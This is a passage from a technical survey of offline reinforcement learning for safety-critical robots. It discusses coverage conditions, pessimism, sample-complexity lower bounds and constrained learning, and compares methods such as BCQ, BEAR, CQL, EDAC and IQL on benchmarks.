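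So the failure rate is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But this bound describes the behaviour policy, with its usual mix of actions. Suppose the target policy always accelerates in this state, while the behaviour policy accelerated in only 10 of the 10,000 visits. Then only ten records bear on the new policy, and the bound becomes

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

or 26%. Getting back to 0.03% would take 10,000 recorded accelerations, and therefore ten million visits if the behaviour policy kept its habits.

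Broader claims need still more data. If a run lasts 1,000 steps and every step carries the same risk, 10,000 clean steps amount to only ten clean runs, so the bound on the chance of a failure per run is again 26%. A designer who wants bounds for 1,000 state-action pairs to all hold at once with 95% confidence can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/1,000. The bound then rises from 0.03% to 0.1% for an action with 10,000 uses, and from 26% to 63% for an action with ten uses.

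### The concentrability coefficient

Theorists describe the mismatch between data and policy with density ratios. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of its steps that policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ(s, a) be that pair's share of the data. The *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between the two:

C^π = max over all s and a of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

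The coefficient is 1 if π produced all the data. If π produced half the data, the coefficient is at most 2, whatever the other half contains. In the counting example, if both policies visit the state equally often, accelerating there has a ratio of 1,000, the same factor by which the number of visits had to grow. If π takes an action missing from the data, the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025) notes in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent policy improvement is impossible in that case without further assumptions.

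Much of the older theory requires a small coefficient for every possible policy. This is especially demanding in safety, because the data must then cover even a policy that drives into the nearest hazard at full speed, which means they must include many accidents. The requirement is even harder to meet in long tasks. If a robot chooses between two actions 20 times and each sequence of choices leads to a different place, random behaviour reaches any given place about once in a million runs, so a policy that always goes there has a coefficient of at least a million.

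A much weaker condition is that the data cover one good policy. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write C* for the coefficient of an optimal policy and analyse a method that needs only this number to be small. With a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's expected shortfall in total reward compared with the optimal policy is at most about

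√( S C* / ((1 − γ)^5 N) )

N is the number of recorded transitions, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data. S is the number of states, each of which needs its own records. C* measures how thinly the data cover the optimal policy. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, which is 100 at γ = 0.99. It is raised to the fifth power, partly because errors build up over those steps. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

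With 100 states, C* = 2 and γ = 0.99, limiting the shortfall to 1 on a scale that runs to 100 would take about two trillion transitions. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, for the same numbers, no method can achieve this on every problem with fewer than about 100 million transitions. They expect a more refined method to close most of the gap. Both figures are for the hardest problems of this size, so a particular robot may need far less data.

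### Why pessimism needs only one well-covered policy

Choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data doesn't work under the weaker condition. In an example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the best action always earns 0.5, and each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Even if the best action makes up more than 90% of the data, there is a fair chance that one of the others appears just once and earns 1, which gives it the highest average. The same selection effect makes learned costs too low, and uneven data make it stronger.

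Pessimism subtracts a penalty that shrinks as records accumulate. For A actions, N(a) records of action a and a permitted error probability δ, the penalty is

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) )

With ten actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty for an action with 900 records is 0.06, so the best action scores 0.44. The penalty for the action with a single lucky record is 1.73, so it scores −0.73.

The proof takes one line. Let r(a) be the true average reward and r̂(a) the recorded one, and suppose that every recorded average is within b(a) of the truth, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If â is the action with the highest score and a* is the best action, then

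r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*)

The chosen action's true reward is at least its score, its score is at least that of a*, and the score of a* is at most 2b(a*) below its true reward. The loss is therefore at most 2b(a*), which depends only on how well the data cover the best action. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) draw the general lesson that a pessimistic method's loss comes only from underestimating the optimal policy.

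Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the argument to tasks with many steps. They subtract a margin Γ from the value estimate at every step and show that the shortfall is at most twice the expected sum of the margins along the optimal policy's path. Without this pessimism, what they call spurious correlation would add to the loss, because the same data determine both the errors and the policy that exploits them. The remaining loss comes from gaps in the data along the optimal path, and they prove that no algorithm can eliminate it.

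For costs, the method adds the margin instead of subtracting it. The chosen action's score is then an upper bound on its true cost, even if the action is rare in the data, though the bound may be too high to be useful. The theorem guarantees only a policy nearly as good as the best one the data cover well, so if every well-covered policy is dangerous, the resulting policy may be too.

The guarantee also requires the margin to be large enough for every action in every state. Jin and colleagues derive such a margin for problems in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Methods that use deep networks often substitute disagreement within an ensemble, without a proof that it is large enough.

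### When coverage and the right network are not enough

The bound that depends on S doesn't help a robot with a camera, which never sees exactly the same state twice and so needs a network that generalises between states. In supervised learning, it is enough to have varied training data and a network whose function class is not too large and contains the right function (*realizability*). These conditions may not be enough in offline reinforcement learning.

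Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, showed that a policy's value can be hard to estimate even when the data have good coverage. In their problem, the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the data cover every direction in feature space as evenly as possible. Ordinary regression would find the weights from relatively few samples if the task had one step, but with H steps any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy.

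The difficulty arises because the data omit one state at each step. Its features combine those of the recorded states so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs, where d is the number of features. The recorded states can lead to the omitted state at the next step, so an error in the final reward is multiplied by this factor at every earlier step. With eight features the factor is 2, and an error of one millionth grows to about 1 over 20 steps. When single rewards are 1 or −1, distinguishing an average reward of zero from an average of one millionth takes on the order of a trillion samples.

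These data covered the features but omitted some states. A learner can need many samples even when the data cover the states too, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) shows. In its example, the concentrability coefficient is at most 16 for every policy, and the learner has to choose between only two candidate value functions, one of which is exactly right. Any method still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

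Their construction uses rewards, but the idea carries over to harm. Suppose a robot can take a familiar route with an expected harm of 3/8, or enter one of a vast number of tunnels. Some tunnels are open, and the robot would enter one of those at random. The rest are closed, and no policy can reach them, but the dataset contains recordings from both kinds without labels. A recording from an open tunnel ends in an accident, with a harm of 1, or in nothing. A recording from a closed tunnel ends in an alarm or in nothing, and the data don't include the cost of an alarm. Two versions of the world fit this description:

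| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tunnels that are open | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of an accident in an open tunnel | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of an alarm in a closed tunnel | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all recordings with an accident | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all recordings with an alarm | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The robot should enter a tunnel in version 1 and take the familiar route in version 2, but the totals in the data are the same for both. An algorithm could distinguish the versions only by using repeated recordings from the same tunnel, and with enough tunnels there are hardly any repeats. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this *over-coverage* because the problem comes from data about places the robot can never visit. They prove a similar result for data that real policies produced. The argument depends on random transitions, since full coverage and realizability are enough in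 a deterministic world.

The standard remedy is to assume a stronger condition, *Bellman completeness*, which requires that the class can also represent the Bellman update of any function in it. Combined with coverage of every policy, this is sufficient. But adding a single function to the class can break the condition, so a bigger network doesn't necessarily come closer to meeting it.

When the data cover only one good policy, even completeness is not enough. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, construct a problem with four candidate value functions that satisfies both realizability and completeness, with C* at most 2. The better of two opening moves earns slightly more immediately and leads to a state where the recorded action is the right one. The other leads to a state where success depends on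 choosing between two actions that never appear in the data. If the difference in immediate reward is 0.01, finding the better move from the rewards takes on the order of 10,000 samples. The learner could instead match records of the same intermediate states, but this is impractical when there are very many states. So a learner can narrow the value function to a few candidates and still not know which policy to deploy.

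These results all describe worst cases, in which knowing how one state behaves doesn't help predict how similar states behave. In a real robot, nearby states usually behave alike, and a network can exploit this, so the results don't show that offline learning must fail in practice. They do show that a broad dataset and a large enough network don't guarantee a correct estimate. Stronger assumptions can restore a guarantee. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) proves that a pessimistic method can compete with any policy the data cover if its class of models contains the true one. For a safety claim, that class would have to include a model that also predicts accidents correctly.

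### Adding a cost limit

Partial coverage is a bigger problem when the policy must satisfy a cost limit. The usual algorithms estimate the current policy's cost and then adjust the penalty weight λ, and training passes through many policies before it settles. Data that cover the final policy well may not cover the intermediate ones, and poor estimates of their cost can push λ in the wrong direction. Such an algorithm may therefore need data that come close to covering every policy.

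Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, found an efficient method that works under partial coverage in linear problems. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, do the same for general classes of functions. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, learns density ratios along with the policy and uses them to reweight the recorded transitions, so it avoids evaluating unsupported intermediate policies. Their theorem rests on these main assumptions:

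- The data cover an optimal policy that respects the limits, with a coefficient of at most C*, and the user knows C*.
- At least one policy meets every limit with some margin φ to spare. This is *Slater's condition*, and it caps the optimal penalty weight at 1/φ.
- The class of value functions contains the right function for every candidate policy, for the reward alone and for certain combinations of reward and safety signals.
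- The class of density ratios contains the one that belongs to the optimal policy.

With high probability, the resulting policy then falls short of the optimal reward by at most ε, and breaks each limit by at most ε, where

ε ≈ C* √( log(I |W| |Π| |Q| / δ) / n )

Both shortfalls are discounted averages per step. I is the number of limits, n is the number of transitions and δ is the allowed probability of error. |W|, |Π| and |Q| are the numbers of candidate density ratios, policies and value functions. These three numbers enter only through a logarithm, so increasing them has a limited effect, much as bounding 1,000 failure rates at once only tripled the bound for a well-recorded action.

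Suppose the limit is 25 costly steps in 1,000, or 0.025 per step. With C* = 10, a logarithm of 50 and a million transitions, ε is about 0.07, so a policy could incur nearly four times the permitted cost and still satisfy the theorem's bound. Reducing ε to a tenth of the limit would take about 800 million transitions, again ignoring constants. A designer could compensate for the error by training with a stricter limit, but only if some policy can meet it. PDOCRL also returns a policy chosen at random from all its iterations, so the guarantee is best read as applying to the average cost of those policies. An individual policy may have a higher cost.

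Ko and colleagues show why they need something like the assumption about every candidate policy, even though it looks excessive. They construct a problem in which the classes contain an optimal solution and the optimal value function, yet the equations for finding a policy also have a false solution. That false solution gives a policy worth 5/8, compared with 1 for the optimal policy.

They also show that a good density ratio can yield a bad policy. Their example has two equally likely states, one idle and one critical, and a single decision between actions 0 and 1. Only action 1 in the critical state earns a reward. The data contain all four combinations equally often, so coverage is close to ideal. Of the two candidate policies, the good one always takes action 1 in the critical state and is worth 1/2. The bad one takes it one time in seven and is worth 1/14. In the idle state, where the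 choice has no effect, the good policy takes action 0 an eighth of the time and the bad one seven eighths.

The learned density ratio puts all its weight on action 1 in the critical state, which is correct, and nearly all its weight on action 0 in the idle state, which is harmless. A common way to turn such a ratio into a policy is to imitate the recorded actions in proportion to their weights. Each record of action 1 in the critical state then favours the good policy, and each record of action 0 in the idle state favours the bad one by almost as much. The result depends on which kind of record is more common, and imitation selects the bad policy with probability at least 1/4, however large the dataset. If failing to take action 1 in the critical state caused an accident, the bad policy would have an accident in 43% of runs, compared with none for the good policy.

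The failure depends on having only two candidate policies, because a more flexible one could match the weights in both states and would be optimal. PDOCRL avoids the imitation step by optimising the policy directly.

### Certifying a different policy

Data that cover a safe policy are not enough to certify a different one. The theorems about pessimism and PDOCRL apply only to the policy that the algorithm returns. In the earlier example of a robot that could brake or accelerate, the data covered braking perfectly, but the policy that sometimes accelerated had an estimated cost of 0 and a true cost of 9.9. To certify a policy, the designer has to add up the uncertainty along that policy's path, so the relevant coefficient is that policy's C^π.

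A policy that rarely departs from recorded behaviour is easier to certify. Its probability of failure is at most

P(failure before any departure) + P(departure)

Until the first departure, the policy stays among well-recorded states and actions, so the data can support estimates of both terms. If the terms are at most 0.5% and 1%, the risk is at most 1.5%, even if every departure ends in disaster. Rashidinejad and colleagues mention a similar relaxation of their theorem, in which the data need not cover state-action pairs that the optimal policy seldom visits.

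Training often produces policies that differ much more than this, as the tandem experiments showed. When actions are continuous, almost every action a policy takes does not appear exactly in the data, so the designer has to assume that similar actions have similar results.

### Which conditions the data can confirm

Designers can count how often each kind of action occurs in the data. If they know both the policy that collected the data and the new policy, they can also compare the probabilities that the two assign to actions in recorded states. Steier recommends estimating coverage in ways like these before any deployment, and holding back the new policy if coverage is poor. These checks can still miss states that the new policy would reach but the data don't include. C* is harder to estimate because it describes an optimal policy that nobody has yet, so a user of PDOCRL has to assume a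 value.

Slater's condition is often easy to confirm. If the behaviour policy's recorded costs are clearly below every limit, that policy is the safe policy the condition requires.

Data can refute realizability but not confirm it. Steier suggests fitting value functions and measuring their Bellman errors on data held out from training. If the errors grow with the length of the task, the function class is too limited. Small errors are weaker evidence because they are measured only on recorded actions. In the tunnel example, both value functions fit the recorded totals equally well, but one is wrong about the risk by a factor of two. Steier says Bellman completeness can rarely be checked in practice.

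A safety claim also depends on how people collected the data, which the data may not show. Jin and colleagues let the experimenter choose actions in any way, even in response to earlier results, but they require the recorded outcomes to follow the real dynamics. A company that deletes runs with accidents before sharing its logs violates this condition. The remaining logs may look normal, but the 10,000 clean visits in them would be no evidence of safety.

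## General methods for limiting extrapolation error

Since no realistic dataset covers every policy, offline algorithms are designed to avoid relying on value estimates that the data do not support. Some restrict which actions the policy may take. Others lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions, leave unrecorded actions out of the Bellman update, or train the policy in a learned simulator with a penalty where the simulator's predictions are uncertain. Researchers designed these methods for rewards, so using them for costs would require changing the signs in the formulas below.

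### BCQ

For problems small enough to store in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues first restricted the Bellman update to next actions that the data contain for the next state. If the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete runs, the restricted update learns the best policy that uses only state-action pairs in the data. From any recorded state, that policy's return is at least as high as the behaviour policy's.

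With continuous states the rule breaks down, because almost every state occurs only once and would leave the policy a single permitted action. BCQ therefore works with actions that resemble recorded ones. It chooses an action in three steps:

1. A generative model proposes n actions for the current state. The model is a variational autoencoder, which learns to turn random numbers into actions like those the behaviour policy took in similar states.
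2. A second network shifts each proposal by at most Φ, in the direction that raises its estimated value.
3. A critic scores the shifted proposals, and BCQ takes the one with the highest score.

The same proposals supply the next action in the Bellman target. BCQ trains two critics and scores each proposal as

λ × (lower estimate) + (1 − λ) × (higher estimate)

with λ = 0.75 and n = 10 in the experiments. Suppose the critics give one action the values 4 and 12, and another the values 7 and 7.4. The first has the higher average, but it scores 6 and the other 7.1, so BCQ prefers the action on which the critics agree.

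The settings n and Φ determine how far BCQ departs from imitation. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, it copies the behaviour policy. As n grows and Φ approaches the full range of actions, it turns into ordinary Q-learning, and extrapolation error returns. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this on expert data, where a larger Φ clearly lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. Raising n makes the samples more likely to include rare, reckless actions. If the generative model generates such an action once in 1,000 samples, ten samples include it 1% of the time and 1,000 samples include it 63% of the time. The critic then picks it whenever its estimated value is the highest.

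BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy in all of the paper's main tests, including the Hopper experiments where DDPG had failed. It also learned well from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time. But the method depends on its generative model to generate actions similar to those in the data. With slightly different settings, BCQ sometimes became unstable on HalfCheetah after 750,000 updates, and Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the model had begun to generate actions unlike those in the data.

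### BEAR and the support constraint

A policy that stays close to the data can also copy its faults. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between the behaviour policy's *distribution*, which is how often it takes each action, and its *support*, which is the set of actions it takes with more than some small probability. If the behaviour policy picks ten actions equally often, a policy that has to match its distribution must choose among them at random, while a policy that only has to stay within its support can take the best of the ten every time.

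Their main theorem describes the trade-off. Let Π be the set of permitted policies. In the long run, the learned policy's shortfall in value is at most

γ/(1 − γ)² × [C(Π) δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) L(Π)]

C(Π) measures how poorly the data cover the policies in Π, much like the concentrability coefficient. δ is the average Bellman error, and L(Π) is the most value that a single update can lose because Π leaves out the best policy. Permitting more policies raises C(Π) and lowers L(Π). At γ = 0.99 the bound equals 9,900 C(Π) δ + 100 L(Π), so an average error of 0.01 adds 99 to the bound even with perfect coverage. The theorem explains why it makes sense to permit some policies but not too many, but it is too loose to predict how a particular robot will perform.

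In practice nobody knows the exact support, so BEAR, the algorithm in the paper, compares a few of the policy's actions with a few recorded ones. Its measure, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), satisfies

MMD² = (similarity among the policy's actions) − 2 × (similarity between the two groups) + (similarity among the recorded actions)

where each term is an average over pairs. BEAR maximises the estimated value while keeping the average MMD at or below 0.05, with a Lagrange multiplier to enforce the limit. Four or five sampled actions worked slightly better than ten. Kumar and colleagues think this is because a small sample shows roughly which actions the data include, but little about how often each one occurs.

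BEAR beat BCQ on data from partly trained policies, where BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation. However, BEAR's performance declined in some long training runs, and the paper leaves finding a stopping rule to future work.

The support constraint applies to one action at a time. Suppose the behaviour policy swerved in 5% of its visits to each of three successive states. A policy that swerves in all three satisfies the constraint at each step, yet only about one recorded run in 8,000 would contain that sequence. The critic must therefore estimate the outcome from separate transitions, and it may never have been trained on the states that the full sequence leads to.

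### An imitation term in the policy update

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got similar results with much less machinery. Their method, TD3+BC, normalises the recorded states and adds one term to TD3's policy update. The policy maximises

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action and λ is a fixed setting α divided by the average size of the critic's estimates. This division keeps the two terms in balance when rewards are on a different scale. (This λ is not the Lagrange multiplier of earlier sections.) The paper uses α = 2.5. Training took 39 minutes, against 4 hours 11 minutes for CQL on the same machine.

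The imitation term discourages unfamiliar actions but does not forbid them. Suppose the recorded throttle is 0, the critic's estimate is 100 + 50 × throttle, and the average estimate is 100. The policy then converges to a throttle of 0.25 with α = 1, 0.625 with α = 2.5, and 1, the maximum, with α = 4. If the upward slope is an extrapolation error, even the default of α = 2.5 moves the policy well away from the data.

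Pulling the policy towards recorded actions helps only if those actions are worth copying. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the problem with 10,000 recorded actions scattered around the point (2, 2), when the best action is (0, 0). Even with the exact value function as the reference, the imitation term kept the policy from reaching the best action. A squared-distance imitation term also works badly when the data contain mixed behaviour. If half the recorded drivers passed an obstacle on the left (−1) and half on the right (+1), the action with the smallest average squared distance is 0, which is straight towards the obstacle.

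ReBRAC, a 2023 successor to TD3+BC, also applies an imitation penalty in the critic's target, which lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to states where the policy departs from the data. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes TD3+BC as roughly ReBRAC without the critic penalty, larger networks, larger batches or layer normalisation.

### CQL

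Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the policy free and changes the critic instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error, so the critic minimises

α × [log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average Q over recorded actions] + ½ × (squared Bellman error)

The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so most of the downward push falls on the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the critic values braking at 10, coasting at 10 and accelerating at 14, and the recorded actions are 90% braking, 10% coasting and no accelerating. The penalty pushes the estimate for accelerating down with strength 0.96α. It pushes the estimate for braking up with strength 0.88α, because the upward push from the average over recorded actions outweighs the small downward push. If accelerating made up 96% of the data, the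 upward and downward pushes on its estimate would nearly cancel.

An earlier form of the penalty, which had no term for recorded actions, gives a lower bound on the value of every action, but Levine and colleagues note that it tends to underestimate values too much. Adding that term loosens the guarantee. With a large enough α, the *average* estimate over the policy's own actions is a lower bound, but the estimate for a common recorded action may be too high. In three test tasks, CQL's estimates were below the true returns, whereas BEAR and ensembles of critics tended to overestimate them.

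The proof for the tabular case assumes that every action appears at least once in every recorded state, so it doesn't directly cover actions missing from the data. It also requires α to be large enough to outweigh the sampling error, which a designer can't measure exactly. The version for a complete learning algorithm also assumes that the policy changes slowly.

CQL usually fails by being too conservative. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert data with random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL performed worse as the random share grew. Another weakness is that the size of CQL's correction depends on how often an action occurs, not on how dangerous it is. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' safety critic has the same weakness.

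### Many critics instead of two

A penalty based on disagreement could be more selective, since it would not apply to an unfamiliar action if the critics gave it similar values. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) tests the simplest version, SAC-N, which trains N critics and uses the lowest estimate in both the Bellman target and the policy update. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between the lowest estimate and the mean grows very slowly with N. It averages about 0.6 standard deviations for two critics, 1.5 for ten and 3 for 500.

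This partly explains why SAC-N needed up to 500 critics to learn stably from one Hopper dataset. An and colleagues attribute the rest of that need to critics that resemble one another. Suppose two critics both estimate the value of a recorded throttle of 0.3 at 10, and both estimates rise by 4 per unit of throttle. At 0.8 both estimates are 12, so there is no penalty, however wrong the slope is. If one slope were 4 and the other −4, the estimates would be 12 and 8, and SAC-N would use the lower one.

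EDAC, an improved version of SAC-N, adds a term that penalises pairs of critics whose estimates slope the same way around recorded actions. With this term, fewer than 50 critics were enough on every Hopper dataset, and EDAC ran faster than CQL. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert trained online, EDAC averaged 85.2 across 18 datasets from simulated robots, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N and 73.7 for CQL. The extra term mattered most when data were scarce. With only 5,000 recorded steps of people guiding a robot hand to turn a pen, SAC-N scored 9.5, plain imitation 25.8 and EDAC 52.1.

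All ensemble methods assume that critics disagree more where data are missing. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in the BCQ paper by training a policy to choose the actions on which 4 or 10 critics agreed most. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still failed to keep to the expert's actions. EDAC adds a training term that makes its critics disagree more, so the size of their disagreement depends on the term's weight as well as on the missing data. A designer therefore can't use the disagreement as an error bar on the value estimate.

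### IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem at its source, since its Bellman update never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. Alongside Q(s, a) it trains a second network V(s), which estimates how good a state is if the agent takes one of the better recorded actions there. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the three updates:

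- V(s) minimises |τ − 1(u < 0)| u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s) and a is a recorded action. The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise.
- Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s'), with no next action in the formula.
- The policy imitates the recorded actions, each with the weight exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

The loss for V defines an *expectile*. At τ = 0.5, it weights underestimates and overestimates equally and gives the ordinary mean. At τ = 0.9, it weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so V rises towards the value of the best recorded actions.

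Suppose the data contain three equally common actions in a state, worth 2, 4 and 12. At τ = 0.9, V settles where

0.9 × (12 − V) = 0.1 × [(V − 2) + (V − 4)]

which gives V = 10.4. The mean is 6, and at τ = 0.99 the result is 11.8. V can never exceed 12, so a fourth, unrecorded action with an absurd estimate of 50 has no effect on it.

The estimates for the recorded actions still have to be accurate. If the 12 comes from one lucky run, a high τ pulls V towards that value, and the update carries the overestimate back to earlier states. This is the selection effect described in the section on low cost estimates, but limited to recorded actions.

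V also differs from the value of the policy that IQL returns. In the example with β = 0.1, the imitation weights lead the policy to take the best action only 55% of the time, so its average value in this state is 8.0, while V is 10.4. This difference would matter if someone used the same construction to report a policy's expected cost. Although the update ignores unrecorded actions, the policy network must still generalise to new states, where it can produce such actions.

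### Learned models

A different approach is to learn how the environment behaves and let the policy practise in the learned version. MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, train several models to predict the next state and reward, and use their disagreement as a warning that the policy has left the data. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write a MOPO-style penalty as

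penalised reward = average predicted reward − η × (standard deviation of the predicted changes in state)

Suppose four models predict that an action will move the robot 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 metres, and that the reward will be 1. The standard deviation of the predicted distances is 0.4. If the penalty is η = 5 times the standard deviation, the policy receives 1 − 2 = −1 and learns to avoid the action. A designer could instead end the simulated run whenever the disagreement between models exceeds a threshold.

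The penalty fails if the models make the same mistake. Four models trained without collision data may all predict that the robot will pass through a wall, and the standard deviation of their predictions would be zero. Small errors also add up over a long simulated run, even if each prediction is close.

Published results for these methods leave out part of the difficulty. Jackson and colleagues note that earlier model-based methods used the real environment's rule for when an episode ends. They kept this practice to make results comparable, though they call it unrealistic. For a hopping robot, the rule includes what counts as a fall, so the algorithm did not have to learn from data which states end a run in failure, which might be the hardest part in a safety application.

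### How the methods compare

In a 2019 Atari comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues, existing methods designed for fixed datasets, like the standard algorithms, generally failed to outperform the agent that had recorded the data. KL-Control, for example, often began well and then collapsed. Fujimoto and colleagues also introduced a version of BCQ for small sets of discrete actions. It permits an action only if the behaviour policy's estimated probability of taking it is more than 0.3 times that of the most likely action. This version outperformed the other methods in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the recording agent without its added noise, so they describe the result as closer to robust imitation.

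Results on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets, have improved a great deal since then. *UNIQ* (2026) reprints scores for nine datasets from three simulated running, hopping and walking robots, taken from a library of standard implementations. They average as follows:

| Method | Main safeguard | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| EDAC | Lowest of many varied critics | 92.9 |
| ReBRAC | Imitation penalty on policy and critic | 89.7 |
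| IQL | No unrecorded actions in the update | 81.6 |
| CQL | Penalty on high values outside the data | 78.3 |
| TD3+BC | Imitation penalty on the policy | 76.4 |
| Plain imitation | Copies the recorded actions | 50.4 |

The ranking of methods changes on other tasks. Jackson and colleagues tested ten methods on nine datasets, which covered mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen as well as running and walking, and counted how many trial episodes each method needed to find good settings. No method did well everywhere. ReBRAC did best at some number of trials on five datasets, and IQL on four. Outside the running and walking tasks, the three model-based methods, including MOPO and MOReL, never ranked above sixth or beat plain imitation. MOPO did better on most datasets with ReBRAC's policy training in place of its own, so the learned models were not the only weakness.

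Imitation is harder to outperform when the inputs are camera images. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that imitation generally did better than CQL on these inputs, and that ReBRAC did slightly better than imitation after it was tuned for each dataset.

Many recent papers use OGBench, a newer collection of harder tasks. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes the D4RL tasks as saturated since 2024. The newer methods mostly use *diffusion* or *flow* policies, which turn random noise into an action, often over several small steps. Such a policy can represent both passing on the left and passing on the right without averaging the two.

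These policies avoid unfamiliar actions in less novel ways. According to *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), IDQL and IFQL learn values by expectile regression, train a diffusion or flow model to imitate the data, and select among its samples when acting. This combines IQL's value update with BCQ's choice among proposed actions. FQL adds an imitation term, as TD3+BC does, but according to *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026), FQL imitates a flow model and compresses the result into a single step. The more demanding test protocol in *Q-Flow* (2026) also adds larger ensembles and pessimistic value estimates.

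Newer methods outperform FQL on OGBench. In *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), FQL averaged 47 on six tasks, compared with 63 for SORL, another flow method, and 68 for the paper's proposed method. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) reports that its method leads FQL and one other fast method by at least 5% across 40 tasks. In both papers the proposed method scored best, so the exact margins deserve some caution.

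Flow policies also don't outperform other methods on every dataset. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists results in which IQL beat FQL on five of eight D4RL locomotion datasets. In the same comparison, ReBRAC scored 39.4 on data from the walking robot's replay buffer, whereas *UNIQ* lists 84.2 for what appears to be the same task. Different settings or dataset versions could explain the gap, but it is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table above.

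New experience can still matter more than the choice of offline method. The method proposed in *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (2026) succeeded in 53% of attempts after offline training on OGBench and in 91% after further training with fresh data. In one group of tasks, its success rate rose from 7% to 75%. Longer training could explain part of the improvement, but the results fit the view that even the best current methods are limited by what their datasets contain.

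### Choosing settings without trying out the policy

All of these methods have a setting that controls how far the policy can depart from the data, and the best value varies by task and dataset. Fujimoto and Gu found that α = 2 and α = 3 worked equally well for TD3+BC, while 1 and 4 were worse on some datasets. The bimanual manipulation paper used 0.2 because the standard 2.5 performed worse on its tasks. For ReBRAC, *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists imitation weights ten times larger for one HalfCheetah dataset than for another.

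Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers usually find such values by running many trained policies in the simulator and keeping the best, often without reporting how many trials they used. A hospital or a factory can't do this safely. Even where a few trials are possible, they can mislead. Among ReBRAC policies trained on one Hopper dataset, Jackson and colleagues found *distractor policies*, which scored lower on average than the better policies but had higher-scoring best episodes. When they gave each policy a single trial, they became more likely to prefer a distractor as they tried more policies.

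Accidents are even harder to detect this way. If a designer tests eight policies for ten episodes each, a policy that causes an accident in 5% of episodes has a 60% chance of causing none during its test. Several of the eight could look equally safe, and the designer would then probably choose the one with the highest reward.

Good average performance is also weak evidence of a low average risk of failure. Fujimoto and Gu compared each policy's worst episode out of ten with its average. Policies trained online were consistent, but all the offline methods they tested produced policies whose performance varied widely between episodes. The offline results also changed a lot from one evaluation to the next near the end of training. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so random action choices can't explain its variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly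 to states outside the data, and say the result calls into question the use of offline learning where safety is critical.

Researchers can estimate each policy's performance from the data instead of running trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) shows how much these estimates can depend on the measure. The researchers compared three methods with an existing controller over five random seeds. One measure was fitted Q evaluation, which trains a separate critic to estimate the value of a finished policy.

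| Method | Change in estimated long-term value | Change in average immediate reward |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | +23.0% | −114.2% |
| BCQ | +10.5% | +0.6% |
| TD3+BC | +9.9% | −2.9% |

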